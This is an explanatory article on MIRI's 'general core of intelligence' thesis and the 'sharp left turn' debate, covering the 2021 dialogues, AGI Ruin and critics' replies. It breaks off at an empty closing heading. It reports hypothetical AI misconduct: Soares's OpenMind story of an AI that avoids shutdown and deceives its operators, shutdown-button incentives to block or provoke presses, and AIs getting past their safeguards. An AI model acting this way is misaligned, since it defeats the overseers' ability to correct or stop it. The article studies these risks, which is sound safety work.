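# MIRI's claim of a general core of intelligence in the 2021 dialogues and the "sharp left turn"

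## What MIRI claimed, and where

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares was its executive director in 2021 and 2022. In those years both argued that general intelligence rests on a relatively simple core of general reasoning, which explains why skill in one difficult field carries over to others. They expected AI developers to produce this core by training, probably without understanding it. They thought an AI that had it would become capable far beyond anything in its training, while the good behavior its developers had trained into it would not carry over. Soares called that point the "sharp left turn".

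If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, developers cannot predict how stronger AIs will behave from the good behavior of weaker ones. Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Quintin Pope, Steven Byrnes and others disputed parts of the claim, mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

### Terms

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023) describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, even though evolution never selected for skill at either. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability.

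Today's AI systems are neural networks, which use a very large set of numbers to turn an input into an output. Developers do not choose these numbers by hand. They start with random ones, run the network on examples, measure its error with a formula called the loss function, and shift every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Repeating these steps many times is called gradient descent. It selects for good outputs in training, regardless of the internal method that produces them.

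A system's training distribution is the set of situations it meets in training. It generalizes out of distribution if it performs well in situations unlike those, as when a driving system trained only on dry roads also copes with snow. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, and the dispute is mainly over whether it still does so in new situations. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) sets a low standard for alignment, counting a powerful AGI as a success if it completes a large engineering task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

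Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean a way of choosing outputs, not the ethical theory. MIRI's index of the 2021 dialogues describes it as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". Such a system predicts what would follow from each output it considers, scores the predicted results, and selects a high-scoring output.

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Consequentialism makes this hard to get because an AI that is switched off achieves very little, so plans that avoid shutdown tend to score higher. *AGI Ruin* puts it as "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI had tried and failed to write down a formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without seeking it.

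In the first of the 2021 dialogues, Ngo and Yudkowsky began with the idea of a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, a handful of groups would have AGI to themselves for between three months and two years. After that, too many groups would have it, and somebody would increase its power to a lethal level. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI to prevent this. Yudkowsky's usual example was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He chose it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act needs, and did not recommend carrying it out.

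*AGI Ruin* points out that developers cannot train an AI for such an act through a million runs in which it fails to build nanotechnology, and that some of the failures would be fatal. The AI has to learn both the skill and the alignment in safer, cheaper training. So much of the argument concerns generalization because both then have to carry over to very different conditions.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

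Yudkowsky put forward an earlier form of the idea in 2008, when he debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He observed that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can still design cars. He took this as a hint that the brain's machinery serves many purposes it did not evolve for. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson thought that developers would have to train many specific skills that did not generalize to one another.

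Thirteen years later, Yudkowsky judged the debate in light of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It learned to predict text and turned out to be capable of many other tasks. Its architecture was simpler than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, and it generalized more than he had argued even complex ones should. In the log with Ngo, he wrote that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin ...".

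This is one party's account of an old argument, and GPT-3 is awkward evidence for it. Ngo agreed that the model counted against Hanson but thought it also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky, since it could do a number of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 was a complicated case, an interaction among "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and very unlike the way natural selection built humans. So he credited GPT-3 with breadth but did not regard it as an example of what he was trying to describe. These two views are consistent, but together they imply that breadth of skill is not enough to show that a system has a core.

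### The 2021 dialogues

The exchange about GPT-3 comes from a series of Discord chats that ran from September to November 2021. Soares moderated the first of them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the logs after lightly editing typos, paragraph breaks and the order of some messages. The Effective Altruism Forum edition, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists the main participants' employers. Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Rohin Shah at DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ngo had by then moved to OpenAI. The participants already worked on risks from AI, so they argued little about whether such risks exist.

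Seven of the logs are relevant to the core or to what would follow from it. The dates and subjects below come from MIRI's index.

| Dates in 2021 | Main speakers | What bears on the core |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 5–12 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Pivotal acts, consequentialism, deep and shallow problem-solving patterns |
| Sept. 14 | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether "consequentialism" helps to predict what powerful AI will be like |
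| Sept. 14–15 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Gradual or fast takeoff |
| Sept. 20–21 | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Takeoff continued; computing power against new designs, in AI and in brains |
| Sept. 25 | Ngo, with replies from Yudkowsky and others | Whether narrow AI can surpass humans in many kinds of science |
| Oct. 19–Nov. 27 | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions; the evolution of human intelligence |
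| Nov. 6–14 | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might generalize less readily than capabilities |

Yudkowsky's usual phrase in the first log was "deep problem-solving patterns", ways of thinking that apply to very different tasks, in contrast to shallow patterns that a system memorizes. Ngo mostly doubted that an AI that is very good at science must also be an agent with goals in the world. The argument with Christiano was about pace. Christiano held that GPT-3 was essentially AGI technology already, and that more computing power would steadily and predictably increase its impact over the coming decades (gradual takeoff). Yudkowsky replied that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that once somebody did, it would very quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world (fast takeoff).

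In the closing conversation, Shah and Yudkowsky revisited the dispute with Ngo, and Soares, Bensinger, Ngo and the investor Jaan Tallinn joined in. A public question session followed.

In a note attached to the logs on November 6, Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe a point as his "main idea" or "primary argument", but to write that he "replied that" something was so. He explained that people have different sticking points, so what he says depends heavily on whom he is talking to. A summary that ranks his arguments is a guess about what he thinks, and is often wrong. He also noticed on rereading that he had come with answers to objections he expected, while Ngo had come with questions, and that this made some of his replies look evasive. The order of points in the logs is therefore poor evidence of how much weight he gave them.

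### The two texts of 2022

The clearest statements came in June 2022. Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong on June 5, and Soares posted *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn* there on June 15. MIRI (2022) announced *AGI Ruin* on its own blog on July 30 as one of "three major new posts". MIRI's site now hosts an undated, revised copy. It has a new opening, which cites a statement on extinction risk that scientists signed in 2023, and it replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use". The passage about the core has the same wording in both versions.

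Yudkowsky called his text a "poorly organized list of individual rants", which he published because otherwise he would have published nothing. Soares wrote that he was "not terribly happy" with his own.

Yudkowsky describes the core in point 22 of *AGI Ruin*: "There's a relatively simple core structure that explains why complicated cognitive machines work". He says this structure is why general intelligence exists, rather than only many unrelated special-purpose solutions, and why humans can walk on the Moon. He adds that alignment has no corresponding simple core. From these two premises he concludes that once capabilities start to generalize at all, they will generalize further out of distribution than alignment.

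In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares illustrated that conclusion with a story about an imaginary company, OpenMind. The company trains its AIs in video games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system begins to generalize well outside its training. The lessons that improved its thinking carry over, such as not convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, but its training to accept shutdown does not. It starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where that is useful. Soares argues that good thinking is an "attractor well" into which many kinds of training pull a system, and that nothing pulls its goals as strongly toward the developers'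 goals.

Soares qualified his claim in two footnotes. In one, he said that the sharp left turn does not depend on an AI repeatedly rewriting itself to become smarter. He meant intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. In the other, he addressed the suspicion that no evidence could count against the theory. He said in advance that he would not be much reassured if language models answered moral questions as well as they answer other questions. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He did not name the thresholds but hoped to recognize them when they were reached, which leaves critics with little they can check. He conceded the inconvenient implication that people who were skeptical in 2022 were liable to stay skeptical until it was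 too late.

The phrase caught on, and LessWrong lists well over a hundred posts and comments that link to *A central AI alignment problem*, the latest from 2026.

### Four claims

The two texts run together several claims that can be true or false separately:

- (a) **A simple core exists.** One relatively simple structure underlies skill in many fields.
- (b) **Ordinary training produces it.** Gradient descent, or something like it, will arrive at the core if developers push for enough capability, whether or not they are looking for it.
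- (c) **Capabilities then generalize far and fast.** An AI with the core masters fields in which nobody trained it, and does so within a short time.
- (d) **Alignment does not follow.** The AI's good behavior in training fails to carry over to the new situations.

A person could believe in a general core of intelligence and doubt that present methods reach it. Yudkowsky came close to this position in September 2021, when he suspected that simply enlarging models like GPT-3 would not be enough. An AI could also generalize far without doing so fast. It might spread into every field of science over twenty years, with many intermediate systems along the way, which is roughly the possibility Christiano defended.

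The claim about alignment needs its own premise. If there were also a simple core of good behavior, training might produce both, and a core of general reasoning would be no special cause for alarm. Alignment could also fail to generalize for ordinary reasons even if no core exists. A reader's review on LessWrong, *Sharp Left Turn*, makes the related complaint that many people in the field took Soares to be observing that capabilities generalize better than alignment, and missed that he was proposing a mechanism. An AI behaving badly in an unfamiliar situation fits the observation but is much weaker evidence for the mechanism.

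Two months after Soares's post, Victoria Krakovna (who posts as Vika), Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind published *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), which divides the threat model differently, into three claims. The first is that capabilities will generalize to many domains, with two optional additions that raise the risk: that they will do so in all domains at once, and that they will do so in a sudden transition. The second is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition. The third is that humans will be unable to intervene, because they either do not notice the problem in time or cannot solve it fast enough.

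In this scheme, the core is an argument for the first claim rather than a separate numbered claim. Krakovna and colleagues also said that their account of what the core consists of was speculative. Their candidates were consequentialism, maximizing expected utility, and "doing things for reasons". Their version doesn't require the change to be fast, whereas Soares described capabilities leaping forward and alignment failing "in the same stroke". Their second claim is that developers' techniques might stop working because the new AI gets its abilities in a new way. Yudkowsky and Soares made a slightly different claim, that the behavior already trained into a system breaks down as that same system grows more capable.

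The claim about human intervention does not match any of the four above. Krakovna and colleagues supported it with another point from *AGI Ruin*, that the world cannot simply agree not to build AGI, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. The claim is about people and institutions as much as machines. Even if the other four were true, the outcome could still be tolerable if developers saw the change coming and had the time and will to stop.

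## The theoretical argument: one simple structure behind many skills

Yudkowsky and Soares inferred the core of general reasoning from what different kinds of hard thinking seem to have in common, not from a theorem or an experiment. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried out that inference on a deliberately narrow case, an AI trained only to prove theorems.

### An AI that only proves theorems

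Ngo imagined a training process in which one system sets mathematical problems and another tries to solve them. He expected the solver to become far better than any human at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the world outside mathematics. He thought that humans pursue goals because evolution gave them emotions and reward signals that drive them to, and that an AI without these could be much safer and not much worse at recognizing patterns.

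Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much the two abilities share. He argued that people prove theorems by reusing what he called deep problem-solving patterns, which their ancestors applied to making stone handaxes and dealing with other people. One such pattern is breaking a goal into smaller goals, as mathematicians do when they prove minor results on the way to a major one. He thought that if an AI learned mathematics this way, its skill could plausibly extend to making tools and manipulating humans.

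He compared this to driving. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. Point 8 of *AGI Ruin* generalizes this, arguing that the methods training finds most easily for the problems people want solved also work on problems they would rather an AI left alone.

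The comparison illustrates the claim but does not support it. Everyone knows that paint has nothing to do with driving, but Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether proving theorems and manipulating people are that closely related. When Ngo asked what the deep patterns were, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining them to anyone. He argued instead that people who don't know what two skills share will think the skills more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, since people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas that serve them would be too quick to assume that any intelligent being must both see and hear. Since ignorance of the mechanisms can bias people in either direction, the argument about bias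 doesn't favor either side.

Yudkowsky partly conceded the point about the theorem prover. He said an AI might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorizing a great many fairly shallow proof patterns and searching very deeply through their combinations, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his model of intelligence did not rule it out. He later added that such a prover would need an outer program to direct the search, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. That program might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself, in which case the prover could be superhuman and still not be an agent.

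Ngo had a different machine in mind, one that understands mathematics, and perhaps some other sciences, more deeply than humans do. Yudkowsky granted only that the shallow kind was possible. His concession still weakens one possible test of the theory, because superhuman results in a difficult field don't show that a system has the core. The proofs that AI systems have since written are therefore weak evidence about the theory unless researchers also know how the systems found them.

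### From mathematics to science

Yudkowsky said he would drop everything for a plan that could save the world with formal proofs alone, but he knew of none. Ngo was hoping for AIs that do science, including research on alignment. Between them they worked out what science demands beyond mathematics:

- **Human judgment.** A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to read and assess a scientific result.
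- **A model of the world.** A scientist makes up hypotheses about real things, so an AI scientist has to represent the world.
- **Experiments.** To choose an experiment, the AI has to search for a setup whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. That is planning by consequences.

Yudkowsky said that an AI that only analyzed data it had no part in collecting would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

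Ngo thought that these requirements came in degrees. Some physics is barely separable from mathematics, and a file of particle collider results is very different from what an AI would see and hear while controlling a body. Good science also requires far less causal influence on the world than running a company does. He concluded that an AI could have more or less of the ability to plan its effects on the world, depending on its training data.

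Yudkowsky replied that the amount of planning matters less than the machinery an AI needs to do any planning at all. His analogy was that people in the 16th century would have found one mRNA vaccine about as hard to make as a hundred million. This is a good answer if planning is like vaccine production, where nearly all the difficulty is in making the first one. It is weaker if planning is more like physical fitness, and the participants did not establish which comparison is better.

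Ngo then described an AI that had practiced only on experiments lasting hours or days. He expected it to reason well over such periods but to forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky brought up Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, had trained on sequences of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. This tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, but a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little, while Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by either. Much of their disagreement was over how far a skill extends past its training, and neither of them had a way to calculate that.

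### Why the core would reach so far

In the next conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gave his shortest explanation of why he expected skills to generalize widely. Ngo had suggested that humans plan well in the modern world only because they can reflect on their own planning, or because the modern world strongly resembles the one they evolved in. Yudkowsky said this was false, writing that "the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." He argued that the idea explaining why a big system works can be much smaller than the system, and can therefore apply very widely.

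For example, a pupil who memorizes ten thousand sums can answer only those, while a pupil who learns to add column by column can add any two numbers, including numbers much longer than any in the exercises. The rule is also far shorter than the list. Soares used an arithmetic example too. A few simple laws lie behind every fact about what happens when people pool their bags of apples and share them out, and he thought that equally simple laws lie behind accurate and useful thinking. Point 22 of *AGI Ruin* argues that the core can be simple and still work almost everywhere because the environments it deals with are highly structured.

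But unlike the rule for addition, the rule for thinking has never been written down. A commenter on Soares's post said they had looked for its foundations in probability theory, the scientific method and the mathematics of ideal agents, and had found every candidate paradoxical or too imprecise. They asked why Soares was still convinced that there was a simple structure for AIs to converge on. The question is fair, but people could add long before anyone had axioms for arithmetic, and an AI might likewise learn a rule that nobody can state.

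Ngo himself objected that abstractions become less useful when applied to the real world. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter. Yudkowsky's early writings relied on it heavily, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without it, largely through more computing power. Ngo suspected that consequentialism might likewise be a sound idea that matters less than other factors in the years before highly capable AI.

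Yudkowsky answered that good abstractions still apply in a messy world. He said his old argument had been correct about its subject, but something else had happened first. Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it relies on the unstated assumption that nothing else will make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this. Ngo had the stronger argument, at least about forecasting, because a simple core may exist without being the main influence on the first very capable AIs.

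### Why goals would not follow

This argument implies danger only if good goals don't spread as easily as skills. Point 21 of *AGI Ruin* gives a reason to expect that they won't. There is roughly one set of right answers about what the world is like and which actions have which effects. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and gradient descent then corrects the belief. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". Gradient descent doesn't similarly correct an AI's goals if they match the developers' wishes on every test but differ elsewhere. There are also many different sets of goals that an AI could examine and decide to keep.

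*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a recent essay from Goodfire AI, illustrates the difference. Suppose that flawed data taught an AI to expect the answer to almost any logarithm problem to start with a 2. It later uses a logarithm in a program that models a suspension bridge in a storm. The program works badly, so the AI tracks down the error and stops trusting its hunch. Now suppose that flawed data taught an AI to seem nice and also to make people psychologically dependent on it. The AI may notice the desire for dependence, but no program will fail in a way that shows the desire was a mistake, so the AI can only use its other desires to decide whether to keep it.

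Soares put the contrast in terms of his attractor well. The well, he wrote, has a "free parameter", which is whatever the AI is optimizing for. A formula makes this concrete. An ideal planner picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is how highly the planner scores that outcome. Experience corrects P, because outcomes that the planner thought unlikely keep happening. It does not correct U. A planner that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to cover the Earth in solar panels can use the same physics and the same search procedure.

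If intelligence doesn't determine an AI's goals, developers might still be able to give it good goals that last. Soares's OpenMind story adds a reason to expect those goals to break as the AI gets better at reasoning. The AI has more reason to keep the lab's lesson against wishful thinking, since ignoring bad news hinders almost any goal. But being shut down also hinders almost any goal, so the AI has reason to drop the lesson about accepting shutdown. If it used to accept shutdown out of habit, it can now work out how that habit hinders its goals. It can still answer OpenMind's moral questions correctly, because that only requires knowing what people approve of.

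Point 24 of *AGI Ruin* compares training an AI to accept shutdown to teaching a system that 222 + 222 = 555 after it has learned the general pattern of arithmetic from many problems. Developers may get it to give that answer in training, but Yudkowsky thinks the exception is very likely to break on unfamiliar problems. He also considers building an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and so never needs correction, but he thinks those values are too complicated to teach on the first try.

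The comparison with 555 assumes that an AI contradicts itself by accepting shutdown, as a system that knows arithmetic does by answering 555. That is true only if the AI already has goals that shutdown would frustrate and deferring to its operators isn't one of its goals. Someone could therefore agree with Soares that nothing pulls an AI's goals toward the developers' goals, and still doubt that good reasoning makes an AI less obedient.

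### Whether reasoning and goals arrive together

In a comment on Soares's post, Ngo granted that there is a logic to accurate thinking and also a logic to pursuing goals coherently, which includes avoiding shutdown. He asked why an AI wouldn't learn most of the first well before the second. He illustrated this with an imagined person before the industrial revolution who has worked out that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing. This person predicts that people will soon command enormous amounts of energy and will therefore soon create enormous amounts of matter. The prediction about matter fails, even though the premise is true, because making even a small amount of matter takes a huge amount of energy.

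Ngo's comparison shows that the argument is missing a step. Even if scientific skill and coherent goals rest on one structure, it doesn't follow that a given amount of one comes with a particular amount of the other. If AIs are excellent scientists but weak planners for a long time, people could use them to work on alignment, as Ngo had hoped from the start. Yudkowsky had said in the first conversation that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that could destroy the world, but that forecast does not follow from the claim that one structure underlies both.

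In a comment on the same post, Pope proposed that values have an attractor of their own. He agreed with MIRI that corrigibility generalizes very badly, but he thought that ordinary values generalize tolerably and that the way an agent weighs its values against one another generalizes best of all, perhaps better than capabilities do. He reasoned that different parts of a trained network specialize in different situations and come to value different things, so the network has to settle these conflicts to act as a whole. It looks for a common policy and checks whether that policy would badly violate one of its values in any situation, much as moral philosophers test a theory with counterexamples.

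Pope called part of this a stretch and said he had not yet presented the case properly. A larger problem is that two agents can reflect by the same method and reach different conclusions if they start from different values. Pope's attractor would therefore help only if training also gave the AI starting values close enough to human ones.

### Whether alignment generalizes further

AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, turned MIRI's claim around. He argued that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, so an AI's grasp of human values should reach further than its skills. He gave five reasons:

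- Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which scores its outputs according to human preferences. The reward model can be a very small network on top of the large one, and it still works well.
- A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad and usually do fine. An agent that wants to get things done has to explore.
- In mathematics and computer science, checking a solution is often much easier than finding one.
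- Few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
- Young children know what they want long before they are any good at getting it.

These reasons vary in strength. The small reward model relies on everything that the large model beneath it has learned, so its size understates what the task requires. This still fits Millidge's view that a model that knows about the world needs to learn little more to know human values. The claim about human problems is doubtful, because people who did great harm have often believed they were doing good. The point about checking solutions holds best when the judge can see the outcome. *AGI Ruin* argues that people overseeing a very capable AI will see only its proposed actions and won't be able to predict the consequences. Millidge himself warned that a powerful model could find outputs that a weaker reward model wrongly scores highly.

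Millidge concluded that AIs will probably be able to understand human values as they grow more capable. Soares had never predicted otherwise. He expected AIs to know what people value but to pursue something else.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) located the disagreement here. He first gave a strong version of the optimists' case. Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. Similarly, if people can give an AI their preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do. He replied that this argument assumes the AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, which the pessimists doubt.

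Byrnes doubted that an AI would keep its original motivation if it could do science without help. Scientists generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build on those. An AI that did all of this alone would keep changing its options and the concepts it thinks in, and its motivation would have to survive each change. As long as people take part in every round, they can say what they want in light of each discovery, and Byrnes accepted that this would make a real difference. He thought many optimists pictured this arrangement because it is how people use AI today, but he didn't expect it to last. He ended up mostly pessimistic, adding "who knows". Millidge's argument therefore gives more reason to think that developers can describe good goals to an AI, but it leaves open whether the AI will keep them.

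### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book concludes that people will, by default, lose control of superhuman AI. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs that don't care about people at all would tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for other ends.

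MIRI put the more technical material in an online supplement. The LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces three parts of it. The supplement calls corrigibility "anti-natural". MIRI argues that solving hard problems means getting around obstacles in ways nobody thought of, and that an AI's safeguards are among those obstacles. An AI that can find a clever solution to an engineering problem will use the same thinking to find a way past a rule that keeps it from its goal.

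The supplement also explains why MIRI's attempts to design an AI with a working shutdown button failed. Let U₁ score how well the AI follows instructions, and let U₂ score how cleanly it shuts down. The button should switch the AI from U₁ to U₂. An AI that is maximizing U₁ will try to keep people away from the button, because the switch would lower its U₁ score. So the designer gives it a combined score, V, which equals U₁ if nobody has pressed the button and U₂ if somebody has. The AI now has no reason to remove the button. But if it expects 10 points from U₁ and 8 from U₂, it will try to prevent a press, and if the numbers are reversed, it will try to frighten someone into pressing. The designer can rescale the scores so that both come to 10, but if a setback then lowers the AI's expected U₁ score to 6, it again has a reason to get the button pressed.

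MIRI took the problem to workshops with mathematicians, and nobody found a good solution. The supplement concedes that this does not exhaust the possibilities, since the world has put far less effort into the question than into string theory. The failures are evidence about ideal planners, for which obedience is clearly not a simple add-on, but their bearing on neural networks is less certain. The supplement argues that trouble in toy models suggests trouble in real life, because the extra complications don't make the problem easier. Ngo had drawn the opposite lesson in 2021, saying that complications push real systems away from the abstraction. An AI that consists largely of trained habits might not maximize any V, and would then avoid this particular problem. MIRI's reply depends on its claim that training such a system to be capable enough will eventually turn it into a planner.

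The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticized one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* and repeated the case in a talk in December 2025. He argued that an AI with motives very unlike a human's could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. His plan is to control AIs' motives and options well enough that people can use their work. This doesn't require an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, or require developers to reproduce human values exactly. But the AI must still be willing to follow instructions in dangerous situations that it never met in training. Carlsmith therefore needs the robust motivation that Byrnes said the optimists were assuming, though over a narrower range of situations.

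## The argument from human evolution

General intelligence is known to have arisen only once, when apes evolved into humans. MIRI draws one lesson from this case about capabilities and another about goals.

Soares used the Moon landing as his example for capabilities, because people built working rockets even though natural selection had never favored skill at rocketry in their ancestors. He also argued that the arrival of humans broke sharply from the earlier trend in what animals can do, since humans with machines far outdo every other species in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry. He expects AI to follow the same pattern.

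The lesson about goals is that greater intelligence improved humans' thinking without turning their goals toward inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. Natural selection favors whatever increases this fitness, but apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they can't reason about fitness at all. Humans can, but understanding fitness did not make them eat and have sex for its sake, and they even invented condoms. Soares added that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they don't want to stop enjoying good meals and eat only as much as reproduction requires.

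Soares listed the answers he usually hears: that natural selection wasn't optimizing very intelligently, that humans may not have been so far above the trend, or that the jump may have come from the invention of culture. He chose not to argue with them in that post. Ngo commented that building AGI will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any alignment method that works will exploit one of the differences. Merely pointing to humans therefore doesn't show which methods will fail. He also asked whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing intelligence.

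### Whether evolution selected for usefulness

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which predates Soares's post, gives an influential answer on capabilities. It argues for a gradual takeoff, defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Chimpanzees seem to be a problem for this view, because they have brains much like those of humans but have had far less effect on the world. If AI follows the same course, a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI might be almost useless.

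Christiano replied that chimps are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for it. Selection steadily improves what it selects for, while other traits can change abruptly. Evolution selected for fitness, and technological ability rose abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise much more evenly. He argued that if general reasoning is as valuable as MIRI believes, developers will give up speed or accept higher costs to get a weak form of it early.

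Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this essay in the September 14 log. Yudkowsky argued that chimps are nearly useless because they aren't general. Building the first nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no species will evolve a separate talent for each of them before any plant exists. Humans built one with brains that evolution had selected for much simpler tasks, such as chipping handaxes.

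He then argued that some fairly small change to a brain must be able to open up a great many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them separate humans from their chimp-like ancestors. He accepted that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but not that it should therefore be smooth. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, saying that Christiano had noted that evolution was different and then assumed smoothness by default. A nuclear pile dies down if each fission causes 0.999 further fissions on average and runs away if each causes 1.001, although the two piles are almost identical.

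Christiano's reply weakens the comparison, because a jump in something nobody was selecting for is poor evidence about something thousands of engineers are working to improve. But selecting for usefulness produces steady progress only if there are useful designs along the way, and Christiano gave no independent reason to think there are many between chimp and human. Yudkowsky conceded it was very plausible that AI would become general with a much less sophisticated brain than a chimp's, and so be weaker at first than early humans were. He doubted this would give people much more time, because developers could quickly give such a system a hundred times more computing power.

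In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) returned to the subject. Yudkowsky called general intelligence "G" and described it as a product that brains make, which beats specialized abilities only once there is a great deal of it. Until very late in history, an investor who wanted faster animals would have worked on the muscles and tendons of cheetahs, or copied falcons, and ignored humans. By the time humans could build something faster than a cheetah, they were close to taking over the planet. Investors in AI might similarly fund specialized robots and overlook the line of research that leads to AGI.

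Christiano understood the analogy but thought it left out the most important question about AI, which is when machines will start to replace people in designing better machines. Nothing in evolution corresponds to this, because early humans did not help natural selection design better cheetahs or better humans. He expected AI that is only mediocre at research to be enormously valuable, and to attract huge investment, years before any AI could take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that once AIs replace humans at such design work, the world is about to end or has already ended.

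Christiano also doubted that general intelligence becomes useful only late. He thought human brains were already excellent at controlling bodies, and that a human brain in an elephant's body would, after some practice, beat real elephants without using tools. He admitted that he knew little about animal movement, and he and Yudkowsky didn't pursue the question, though zoologists could help to settle it. He granted that one species pulling tens of millions of years ahead of its competitors looked more like Yudkowsky's picture than his own, but he thought this was weak evidence about companies, which can pool money and staff.

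*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, ends with only a small shift toward expecting very fast takeoff. It also notes that Christiano's "gradual" takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Pope's explanation from culture

Christiano explained why the human jump might not recur without saying in detail what caused it. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, proposed a cause. The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Its argument has four steps:

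1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they have learned dies with them. Only their genes reach the next generation.
2. Learning within a lifetime is far faster than evolution. Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. The brain then makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time that natural selection takes to make one.
3. Humans can pass on part of what they learn through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of it survives, knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution can add to it (1.2 billion divided by 10,000).
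4. Human abilities therefore took off when culture began to accumulate, although individual brains had been improving smoothly all along.

On this account, nearly all the learning that animals did was wasted until humans found a way to keep more of it. Pope argued that AI developers have no similar store of wasted learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, rather than training millions of small models, deleting each one and then slightly adjusting the design. Each new model does start from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last one that reusing the earlier training would not produce a jump like the one humans made.

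Pope compared evolution to a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers also have to worry about fires, but they can't learn anything about their own fuel tanks from that company. He concluded that if people understand why the human jump happened, and its cause is absent from AI, they should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress.

He did not rule out a fast takeoff. AIs might speed up AI research or collect their own new training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biology experiments. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and easier to manage because researchers can study early forms of both. He also expected the gains to be less general. In his view, humans became so versatile because science kept widening what people could learn, and a sudden increase in AI's generality would need a similar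 widening of its training data.

### Whether culture explains the jump

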